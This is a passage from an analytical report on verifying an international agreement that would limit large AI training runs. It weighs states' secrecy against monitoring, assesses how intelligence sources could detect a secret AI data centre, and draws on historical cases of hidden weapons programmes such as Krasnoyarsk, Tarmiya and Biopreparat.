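However, officials may overestimate the harm from exposure. During the negotiations that led to the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet military resisted inspections. Coe and Vaynman cite memoirs and Politburo accounts showing that the political leaders came to see this resistance as mostly a way of hiding waste and incompetence. Inspections might embarrass the generals but would have little effect on the balance of power. The leaders dropped their opposition to inspections, and the treaty became possible.

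In the example, if scheduled visits to the classified site would do 6 points of damage but officials estimated 14, the states would reject an agreement that would benefit both. A secrecy label records an official's judgement that disclosure could do damage, so it doesn't show which figure is right. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement because the material they would need is secret.

Embarrassing secrets can still matter militarily. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections partly because they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". Such exposure could have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. A state whose AI data centre was half idle for lack of working chips might have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

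### Distinguishability and integration

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute the difference to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on a technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely a technology is used within the armed forces and the civilian economy. A monitor needs more access when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is highly integrated.

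| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles (long-range missiles in the 1970s) | Exposure is the main problem, so states restrict inspections or rely on intelligence (warships) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Detection is the main problem, but states may accept close inspection (nuclear material) | A "dead zone" where agreements fail (anti-satellite weapons after 1970) |

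Vaynman and Volpe examined 29 cases covering 24 weapons technologies. Five fell in the dead zone, and of those only biological weapons produced an agreement, which had serious verification problems. In the anti-satellite talks of the late 1970s, the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Inspection might have settled such questions, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures involved could create "an unacceptable risk".

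Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to distinguish, since the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb. But the technology has few uses, so inspectors who see a whole civilian nuclear programme learn little about a country's other military forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage, but mentioned no wider military danger. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out these inspections, has reported no substantiated leak of the information it collects, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023).

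A large data centre is fairly easy to distinguish from other buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an analysis suggesting that outsiders can detect sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth the size of the reference site. It cautions that this is a single study and that researchers have done too little work on deliberate concealment. Outsiders have a much harder time telling what the chips are computing, because an operator can switch them from answering customers' questions to training a model without changing anything visible from above.

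The reference agreement covers both civilian and military runs, so the monitor only has to tell large training runs from other computing. It doesn't have to determine whether a run is civilian or military.

Data centres are also highly integrated, because the same cluster can serve companies, researchers and intelligence agencies. Daley puts frontier compute somewhere between missile silos, which are large and fixed, and biotechnology, where a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A government could reduce this integration by housing large training runs in a separate building, away from weapons and intelligence work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) includes keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites among its best practices. A national project that followed this advice might be easier to inspect than a mixed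 commercial cluster, even if it were more secret.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". This forecast is about military AI systems, whose purpose may be visible only in their code. It is not a result from their 29 cases, which exclude components such as microprocessors. It therefore applies only partly to an agreement about large training runs.

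### Who decides what is adequate

In practice, the minimum is a political choice, as it was in the 1963 test-ban talks, rather than the result of a calculation like the 60% in the worked example. Daley draws this point from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, whose dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), examines why states agreed on verification for some accords and not others.

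A government that requires certain verification cannot sign any treaty. Defending the missile treaty in 1988, Secretary of State George Shultz told senators that "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", in testimony quoted by Harack and colleagues. An opponent of a treaty can exploit this by demanding a very high chance of detection. If a legislature insisted on 96%, even the commercial site in the table would fail, with no change to the site or the instruments. Daley expects some demands of this kind to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements" and others to expose real defects.

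American procedure leaves room for such disputes. When a president submits a treaty to the Senate, the Secretary of State must sign a formal assessment of verification, and the intelligence agencies will probably supply a separate assessment of monitoring, as The Foreign Service Journal (2009) explains. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* describes an argument over a proposed ban on producing material for nuclear weapons. The Bush administration had found that the ban could not be effectively verified. Hawks feared that Obama's officials would reverse the finding to suit the negotiations, while supporters of arms control thought the original finding had been political. The official responsible for reporting on verification would also help negotiate the treaty.

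Secrecy makes arguments about compliance harder to settle. *Politics of verification*, written about Soviet compliance, notes that both sides exaggerated and that the public had few facts to judge them by, because nearly all the relevant information was secret. Many legislators would have the same difficulty judging claims about a classified AI site.

Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role than Gallagher does. They argue that hawks can block agreements only because the trade-off leads each state to refuse the monitoring that would satisfy the other's hawks. This seems right when hawks have a fixed standard, but less convincing when they oppose any agreement and raise the standard after each concession.

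### Daley's feedback argument

Daley argues that better monitoring technology can hinder verification, even though it gets more evidence from less access. Software that detects a forbidden training run can also extract other information from innocent data. Routine compliance reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures may show how reliable a country's computing is. Fearing this, the host provides less data. The monitor becomes less certain and asks for more access, and domestic opponents use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which renews the host's fear.

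The argument assumes that the same data contain both evidence of compliance and other secrets, that better analysis helps to extract both, and that the host judges access by the worst an adversary could do with the data, including with future software. The first two assumptions are plausible, since verification and intelligence gathering use exactly the same instruments, as SIPRI's *The technology of verification* points out. The third fits how security agencies tend to think, though a government can overrule them, as the Soviet leaders did.

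The loop also requires a host that can withhold the data. A state can hide things from satellites, but it cannot stop them from photographing its territory. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the 1972 limits on strategic missiles possible after similar talks had failed in 1964. In that case, better monitoring made agreement easier because it removed the need for inspectors.

Suppose that better analysis triples every security cost at the commercial site in the table, to 3, 12 and 24. Both kinds of visit are now too revealing. If the same analysis means that declarations alone give a 55% chance of detection, an agreement is no longer possible. If they give a 65% chance, the agreement survives with less access than before. Daley has shown that better analysis can narrow the room for agreement, but whether it will depends on how much it improves detection compared with how much else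 it reveals.

### Separating the compliance signal from the secret

The most direct reply to Daley is that monitors don't need the raw data. Engineers can write a program that reports one result and keeps nothing else, whereas a human inspector can't forget what he has seen. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes how this could work between the United States and China. Both sides inspect the code in advance, the side being inspected runs it on its private data, and the other side sees only a result that it can confirm is genuine. The strictest version is a zero-knowledge proof, which *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) defines as a proof that lets the verifier check a claim without learning anything about the hidden data beyond what the claim itself reveals.

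If this worked perfectly, it would remove most of the trade-off at a declared site. Suppose the reference site reported each month only whether any undeclared run had crossed the threshold. A compliant host would always report no, so even a very capable analyst would learn almost nothing else from the reports. A monthly report of chip use would reveal much more. The content of the reports therefore matters as much as the security of the system that produces them.

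Daley accepts the aim and calls the required property "filterability". The system should separate the compliance claim from everything else, and the host should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed. He thinks no one has yet shown that this can be done for frontier compute against a hostile state. Harack is more hopeful but concedes that today's commercial tools, which protect data while a chip is processing it, may not withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. Harack and colleagues think rules on data centre computation can't be verified today but expect that they could be after five years of serious effort.

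The host must also believe that a filter leaks nothing, and the monitor must believe that the data going into it are complete and real. Checking either would probably bring foreign engineers close to the hardware at least once, and officials at a classified site would count that visit as exposure too.

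## What intelligence can learn about a secret AI project

If officials keep foreign engineers out of a classified data centre, a rival would seem to depend on intelligence alone to judge compliance. Whether that would be enough depends on what each kind of intelligence can observe and how large a site has to be before anyone notices it.

Much of the public evidence on what intelligence can learn about a secret AI project comes from Epoch AI, a research group that maps large AI data centres using satellite images, permits and other open sources. Intelligence agencies can also use informants and intercepted communications, so they can probably find more than Epoch AI. But many of Epoch AI's best leads are documents that a secret project would not publish.

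### Satellite and thermal images

An AI data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which it must release outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish such a site from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on or around the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Repeated images show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs, so a monitor can follow a site for months before it opens.

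Analysts can estimate a site's size from its cooling equipment by counting the cooling units and working out each one's capacity from the number and width of its fans. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model converts this to 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. The group expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

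Estimating computing capacity from power use adds another error, because some chips do more work per watt. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment, while the Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, has about 1,240. The reference site has roughly 100 megawatts of computing equipment, not counting cooling. An analyst who knew that figure but not the type of chip might estimate anywhere from 79,000 to 124,000 H100-equivalents. The site could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 37 days at the low estimate or 23 days at the high one.

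The detection limit mentioned earlier, about 10,000 H100-equivalents, rests on little evidence. *How to Catch a GPU* equates it with 10 megawatts, based on a classifier written by Joshua Clymer. The classifier recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The largest of those four had a capacity of 3.2 megawatts, so the limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Searching a whole country is also harder than recognising known data centres, because the classifier must avoid flagging too many other buildings by mistake.

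Cooling requirements support the figure better. Large cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need them but would fit in about 2,000 square metres. Towers would be unusual on a building that small, since only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and a site of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

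Thermal images can add evidence that a site is running, because busy chips give off heat, but the images don't show what the chips are computing. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a data centre has started operating. A state can keep foreign drones out of its airspace, but satellites can also carry infrared sensors. Baker and colleagues think such satellite images would be most useful alongside inspections of suspect sites.

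### Electricity supply

A site that draws 130 megawatts needs a substation and heavy transmission lines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, relies partly on detecting this infrastructure in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues note that even public satellite images show the lines feeding aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power. They rate power monitoring as very useful for international verification at 10,000 H100-equivalents and above, and give it no role below that.

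*How to Catch a GPU* is more cautious about a site of the same size. A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, as does a smelter, a chip factory or a paper mill. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, averaging 75 megawatts of capacity, with individual sites of up to 500. Judged only by its electricity use, the reference site could be mistaken for one of the larger mines.

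The two assessments differ mainly because MIRI's treaty would send inspectors to places with unusually high power use, including every smelter if necessary. Without inspectors, electricity data only narrows the search. The utility holds the detailed records, so a foreign government would need the host's cooperation or a spy to get them. It can judge from satellite images how much power the lines could carry, which helps estimate a site's size, but not how much power the site has used.

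### Chip sales and supply-chain records

Chip records can provide evidence of a secret project regardless of the size of its buildings. An analyst starts with the number of chips manufacturers have sold and tries to account for all of them. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 78% of the world's frontier AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them.

The 20.2 million must be H100-equivalents rather than a count of physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Google holds the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the group estimates total sales and divides them among owners using manufacturers' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It does not trace particular chips to their buyers. The results are the middle values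 of a statistical model, and they show who owns the chips but not where the chips are or who uses them.

Five American companies also account for most of the 78%. They own 71% of the total, according to Epoch AI, which would be about 14 million of the 15.7 million. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers, whom Epoch AI treats as one group. If China built the reference site, it would need about 9% of that group's chips, and this would not change the published figures.

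Smuggling makes the Chinese total uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. The rest depends mostly on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected, which Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Even the low end of that range would fill the reference site almost three times. But dozens of vendors sell these chips, many in small lots, so a large national total doesn't mean any one buyer has 100,000.

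Beijing would have a similar problem with the United States. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of Google's own chips at 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and the difference between those figures equals fourteen reference sites. Each government has its best records on the chips that its own companies sell, because it can demand sales records from companies such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips.

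*How to Catch a GPU* uses the ownership figures to limit how large a hidden cluster could be. According to the paper, further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is still enough for ten reference sites. The limit also assumes that chips with a known owner are not used for secret work. But a government could contract with a known company for classified computing, as American agencies already do, and the figures would still list the chips under the company's name.

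Tracking all chips from the factory onwards would be much stronger. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer it to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and because several smaller sites may be able to train one model together. But this would require monitors in factories or security features on chips, and so the cooperation of the states involved. With intelligence alone, chip records can suggest a state's total capacity, but rarely where it is.

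### Signals collection

Network traffic leaving a site gives an intelligence agency only a weak signal of a training run. During training, chips constantly exchange adjustments to the model in a distinctive pattern, but *How to Catch a GPU* points out that this exchange stays on the site's internal network, where an outside listener can't observe it. The traffic that leaves the building is modest and irregular. The paper gives no minimum site size for this method, because the weakness of the signal has little to do with size.

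Sensors near a site can also pick up vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions from its equipment. They can help confirm that a suspected building holds machinery, but they are little use for finding sites that nobody suspects yet.

Breaking into the project's systems could reveal much more. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes state cyber-espionage organisations with over 1,000 staff, which can spend years on one target and combine hacking with recruiting insiders. The article treats them as a threat to an American project, but a successful operation would also show a rival what the project was doing. Intercepted messages might reveal a training schedule, and stolen files might include test results or even the weights, none of which can be obtained by any other technical method.

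A government can't plan a verification regime around such a success, though, because it doesn't know in advance whether the operation will work or how long the access will last. Using the evidence in public could also show the other side how to cut off that access. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem in their draft treaty. It would create a special office to receive intelligence from governments, and the office would have to convince their agencies that sharing it carried little risk.

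### Open sources and human intelligence

Epoch AI finds most of its data centres through company announcements, news reports, existing databases and social media, then checks them against images and permits. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, this work has located sites that hold 15% of the world's frontier AI chips.

The other 85% were not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI began the database with 13 of the largest data centres in the United States, choosing sites that were well documented, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. It has since expanded the database to 96 sites. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is an estimate from chip sales.

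The rise from 15% to 46% shows how much a small group can find when it keeps looking, but mostly in a country where companies advertise their projects and local governments post permits online. Epoch AI also warns that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, and the reference site is close to that size.

Open sources can still reveal state work in a more secretive country. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates security threats, searched government documents from Xinjiang in western China and found references to American and Taiwanese technology in data centre projects there. It also reported that a state-owned telecoms company runs at least four data centres in the region and serves bodies designated as military or intelligence agencies. These projects left records because officials had to buy equipment and sign contracts. A properly classified project would leave fewer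 public records, but its suppliers might not know they were working on one. Baker and colleagues suggest the makers of specialised data centre components could help reveal a hidden site.

People with inside knowledge can disclose any of the six objects of secrecy, including the purpose of a training run. A large data centre needs researchers, operators, cooling technicians and equipment vendors, who each know part of the project. A technician might reveal the site's size without knowing what the chips compute, while a researcher might know about the run but not where the chips are. Smaller sites employ fewer people, so a leak is less likely, though nobody has worked out a size threshold.

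Scher and colleagues rate human intelligence and interviews as only somewhat useful for international verification, at every size of site. They rate whistleblower programmes as very useful. But they expect states to sign their treaty only when fear of AI is widespread, which would give insiders a strong motive to report violations. An engineer on a classified project might be much less willing to risk prison to report a run whose only violation was that it hadn't been declared.

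### MIRI's case that large covert projects would be found

Scher and colleagues argue that these sources together would make a large secret project very hard to hide. The building, its heat and its power lines are visible from above. Many people have to know about the project, and any of them could reveal it. Scher and colleagues also expect that even classified government programmes will have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Governments could start collecting intelligence before an agreement took effect, so that they had a list of large sites on the first day.

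The argument is persuasive for large buildings. The sources are partly independent, so one may find a site that another misses. If satellites had a 60% chance of finding a site and human sources had an independent 50% chance, at least one would find it 80% of the time.

In addition to intelligence gathering, the treaty's drafters want inspectors to visit any site suspected of holding many chips, because they think someone has to confirm in person whether the chips are there. They concede that states may be unable to gather intelligence on some of a rival's work, "such as efforts conducted inside military facilities", and a classified national project might well be in such a place. They estimate smuggling into China at between 100,000 and 1 million H100s, which is enough to supply at least one reference site.

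Violations of the treaty are also easier to prove than violations of the reference agreement. The treaty forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility, so finding an unmonitored data centre would be enough to prove a violation. It has to be this strict because it limits training to only 10²⁴ operations, which the reference site could reach in about seven hours. The reference agreement allows large data centres, so finding one that was missing from the chip inventory would justify asking questions but would not show that anyone had trained a model there.

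Concealment makes every method less reliable. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be hard.

### The reference site seen from outside

The reference site is large enough that a capable intelligence service would probably notice it during construction. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a commercial data centre in Nebraska, about twice as large, holds 199,000 H100-equivalents and has 237 megawatts of computing equipment. The estimate is based on satellite images, cooling equipment, regulatory filings and what is known about Google's chips. However, it lists the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Outsiders will find it harder to tell which agency is using a classified site, because less is publicly documented about it.

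| Object of secrecy | What a rival would probably know about the reference site | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| That the project exists | That a large data centre exists; less often that it serves a secret AI project | Satellites, open sources, informants |
| Where it is | The exact place, probably before it opens | Satellites |
| How large it is | Power to within about 40%; computing capacity less precisely | Cooling equipment, power lines |
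| What it computes | Whether the chips are busy, but seldom whether they are training a model | Thermal images; hacking or informants for more |
| Its weights and methods | Nothing, unless espionage succeeds | Hacking, informants |
| Its test results | Nothing, unless espionage succeeds | Hacking, informants |

The reference agreement requires the first three in full and the fourth in part. A rival would therefore have most of the information it needs to check a list of sites, but very little for checking a list of training runs.

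### What silence and an alarm are worth

Intelligence can miss a secret site or report one that doesn't exist, so its value depends on what analysts believed before they looked. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the other state has a secret site of this size. If the site exists, they have an 80% chance of detecting it. If it doesn't, there is still a 5% chance that they mistake something innocent, such as a cryptocurrency mine, for one. These numbers are invented, since no public study measures either rate for a search of a whole country.

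If the analysts find nothing, the chance that a secret site exists falls to

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.020 ÷ 0.875, or about 2%.

If they raise an alarm, it rises to

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.080 ÷ 0.125 = 64%.

Finding no evidence of a secret project is fairly reassuring here, but less so if the search is weaker than the analysts think. If the search had a 40% chance of detecting a project, finding nothing would leave the probability that one exists at about 7%.

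An alarm is harder to act on. Innocent cases are so much more common than secret projects that more than a third of alarms would be false, even though the method wrongly flags only 5% of innocent cases. Few governments would want to abandon an agreement on those odds, so most would ask for a visit. The alarm would also fail to settle disagreements within a government. An official who had put the chance of a secret site at 2% would now put it at 25%, while one who had started at 30% would now put it at 87%, so the two could recommend opposite policies even if they agreed on what every photograph showed.

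Now suppose that everyone knows about the site, and the question is whether it is carrying out an undeclared training run this month. The analysts again start at 10%. Thermal images show the chips working hard, which they would do 90% of the time during a training run and 80% of the time when doing other work. The probability becomes

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.09 ÷ 0.81, or about 11%.

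The images have barely changed the analysts' view, and sharper ones would not help. Intelligence alone could do much to verify that a large site exists, where it is and roughly how big it is. But to learn what its chips computed during the 29 days of a threshold run, a government would need a spy, a successful hack or the host's cooperation.

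## How well intelligence alone has caught secret state programmes

Past attempts to find secret weapons programmes give a rough idea of how far a government can rely on intelligence without inspectors, and the results have been uneven. Intelligence services have found some large sites before the sites began operating, but a Soviet germ-weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff stayed mostly secret for about sixteen years. In 2002 American agencies were confident that Iraq had weapons that did not exist.

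### Large buildings and their purpose

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a new radar station near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could help guide interceptor missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reports that the ten-storey station had been under construction for several years, while *Soviet ABM Breakout*, a commentary from the time, says it had been two years. Cloud and the long Arctic night had delayed its discovery, but American analysts still found it about four years before they expected it to operate, in 1987.

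American officials were certain that the radar existed but disagreed with Moscow about its purpose. Moscow said it would track spacecraft. A classified American report concluded that it could not track space launches and that it closed the last gap in Soviet radar coverage against incoming missiles, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. In 1984 the Federation of American Scientists still thought the dispute came down to "the interpretation of intent". The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, settled it in 1989, six years after the first photograph of the radar, by telling parliament that the station was an open violation of the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported.

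Outsiders also learned of Iran's two main uranium enrichment plants before they were in full operation. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz. Western agencies may already have known about it. The second plant, Fordow, lay inside a mountain near Qom. The American, British and French leaders revealed it in September 2009, a few days after Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it was building another plant. American officials said they had watched the site for several years and waited to reveal it until they were confident of its purpose. Fordow did not start enriching uranium for another two years.

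Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War shows that analysts can know about a building and still misjudge it. Davis and Kay (1992), who served on UN inspection teams there, report in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that Iraq had employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and spent perhaps $5–10 billion in ten years. Its most important plant, at Tarmiya, used powerful magnets to separate the kind of uranium needed for bombs. The United States had used this method in the Manhattan Project, and Iraq started from the published American data. Most experts thought the method too inefficient for anyone to choose again, so few were looking for it.

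During the war, analysts thought Tarmiya might be a missile factory or a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium. It had no air defences or rings of fences to mark it as important, because the surrounding area was closed to civilians. Its main power line ran underground. Then an American plane, diverted from another mission, happened to fire a few rockets at the largest building, and reconnaissance showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment. The Americans now knew the building was important, but not why. The first UN inspectors ruled out missiles and centrifuges, and an engineer who fled Iraq during their visit described the magnet project. Iraq had begun work on the method in 1982, nine years earlier.

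Tarmiya had a 175-megawatt substation, more than enough to power the reference site. A modern data centre is easier to recognise, since analysts know what its cooling equipment looks like. But they would be less likely to recognise a state's AI site if it used an unfamiliar design or stood inside a military base that already drew a lot of power.

### The two atomic bomb projects

The Manhattan Project built enormous plants, but the Soviet Union had no satellites to photograph them and relied on people instead. Soviet sources reported the British and American effort shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, used only public information. In 1942 he noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from foreign journals, inferred that Western scientists were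 working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin, according to a short biography, Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

The missing articles probably mattered less than the spies did. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw Flerov's letter. When Stalin approved a small bomb programme in late 1942 or early 1943, he had intelligence reports as well as appeals from his own scientists, according to notes on a letter by Kurchatov, the physicist who led the work. Missing articles would also be a weaker clue for AI, because leading companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons and further gaps in publication might not stand out.

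Spies gave the Soviet Union information about the American bomb that it could not get from journals. *Oscar Seborer*, an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, names Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass as wartime spies there. By October 1945 the head of the Soviet programme had a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the first Soviet test, says spying saved Moscow a year or two. This was the most complete penetration of any secret programme discussed here, but it depended on a few scientists who were willing to help. A state negotiating an AI agreement could not assume it would find such people.

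The United States had much less success tracking the Soviet bomb programme. It knew the programme existed but misjudged when the bomb would be ready. Steury (2005) traces the estimates in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. In October 1946 analysts predicted a bomb between 1950 and 1953 and called such forecasts "educated guesswork". By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date. They repeated that date on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

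The analysts went wrong mainly because they trusted pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable uranium. They had good evidence that it had more. An informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, roughly a hundred times American production. Calcium that pure had no use except to make uranium metal, and this was enough to make up to 60 tons a month. Since the known uranium reserves could not support a project of that size, the analysts set the calcium figures aside and kept their estimate. The Soviets had been using deposits in the Urals since 1946, and no Western agency had direct evidence of them.

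The test itself was much harder to hide. On 3 September an American aircraft with special filters picked up radioactive debris on a routine flight between Japan and Alaska. Laboratories confirmed that the debris came from a bomb, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September. Burr adds that the sampling flights had become routine only that spring, and that three days before Truman's announcement, CIA analysts again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

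### Germ weapons behind a civilian front

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned an entire class of weapons but provided for no inspections. In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, an organisation that developed germ weapons under cover of civilian biotechnology. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) counts 52 sites and puts employment across the whole system at 50,000 or more at its height. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of any site's activity, but it gave each site an innocent reason to own fermenters and employ microbiologists. Western governments were also looking less carefully, since several had closed their germ-weapons intelligence desks after the treaty.

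The clearest early warning came from an accident in spring 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, the first report appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in West Germany. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring, whose importance they had not realised at the time, and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks.

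Even so, Western agencies did not know how large the programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, his account showed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes documents showing that Soviet leaders debated how to maintain the cover-up and rebuffed Western protests. British and American experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and a second senior defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, convinced their governments in 1992 that the work was continuing.

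The defectors also knew only part of the programme. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to know about the highest-level decisions. They could describe their own laboratories in detail but knew much less about how the armed forces planned to use the weapons. An engineer on a secret training run might likewise know the model well without knowing why the state wanted it.

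### Where frontier AI fits

The historical cases fall into two broad groups according to how much the secret activity showed from outside.

| Programme | Physical trace | What exposed it | How long it took | How sure the watchers were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Large | Satellite | Two years or more | Certain of the building, divided over its purpose |
| Natanz and Fordow | Large, partly underground | Exiles; Western intelligence | A few years | Confident about Fordow before going public |
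| Iraq before 1991 | Large, but misread | War, a defector, inspectors | About nine years | Unsure what the main plant was for |
| Manhattan Project | Large, but out of Soviet view | Spies | Months | Sure enough to start a rival project |
| Soviet bomb | Large plants deep inland; radioactive debris | Air sampling | Five days after the test | Wrong about the date, then certain of the test |
| Soviet germ weapons | Small | An accident, then defectors | About sixteen years | Suspicious, but far too low on size |

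Like the radar and the enrichment plants, a large AI data centre takes a long time to build, and satellites can photograph it. A rival found the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983 despite cloud and darkness, and a rival today would probably find the reference site, since some satellites now carry radar that works at night and in bad weather.

The work inside the data centre is closer to the germ-weapons programme, because in both cases the equipment also has legal uses and outsiders depend mostly on informants. Training is in some ways harder to catch than germ-weapons work. Biopreparat operated for more than fifteen years before its first senior defector left, while a threshold run at the reference site lasts 29 days and needs far fewer people. A training run also produces nothing like the debris from a nuclear test. A state might reveal a new model by using it, for example in unusually skilled cyberattacks,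 but by then the run would be over.

The Soviet bomb shows the risk of forecasting a rival's progress from what it seems to lack. An analyst who believed China had too few advanced chips to train a certain model might dismiss a report of unusually large purchases of networking equipment. Because estimates of smuggled chips are so uncertain, the analyst would have reason to doubt the chip total before doubting the report.

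### Programmes that nobody found

The table includes only secret programmes that eventually came to light, because historians cannot study the ones that stayed hidden. If states had successfully hidden four more, the table would look the same. So although it can show how particular programmes were discovered, it cannot show what share of all secret programmes are discovered.

Some discoveries also depended on events monitors could not have arranged. If Pasechnik had stayed in Leningrad and the Soviet Union had survived, a study written in the 1990s might have had little to report beyond an unresolved dispute over the Sverdlovsk outbreak. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, foreign inspectors would probably not have entered Tarmiya. Part of the Soviet germ-weapons programme may still be hidden. Davis wrote in 1999 that the capability of the old military sites remained largely unknown, and Zilinskas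 found them still closed to outsiders in 2016.

The public record leaves out some successes as well. Intelligence services often keep their discoveries quiet to protect their sources, as Western governments did for years with Fordow. Historians did not publicly identify Oscar Seborer as another Soviet spy at Los Alamos until 2019. The true rate of discovery could therefore be higher or lower than the known cases suggest. But a government relying on intelligence alone should worry more about the undetected programmes, because those would break an agreement.

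### Why an accusation may fail to convince

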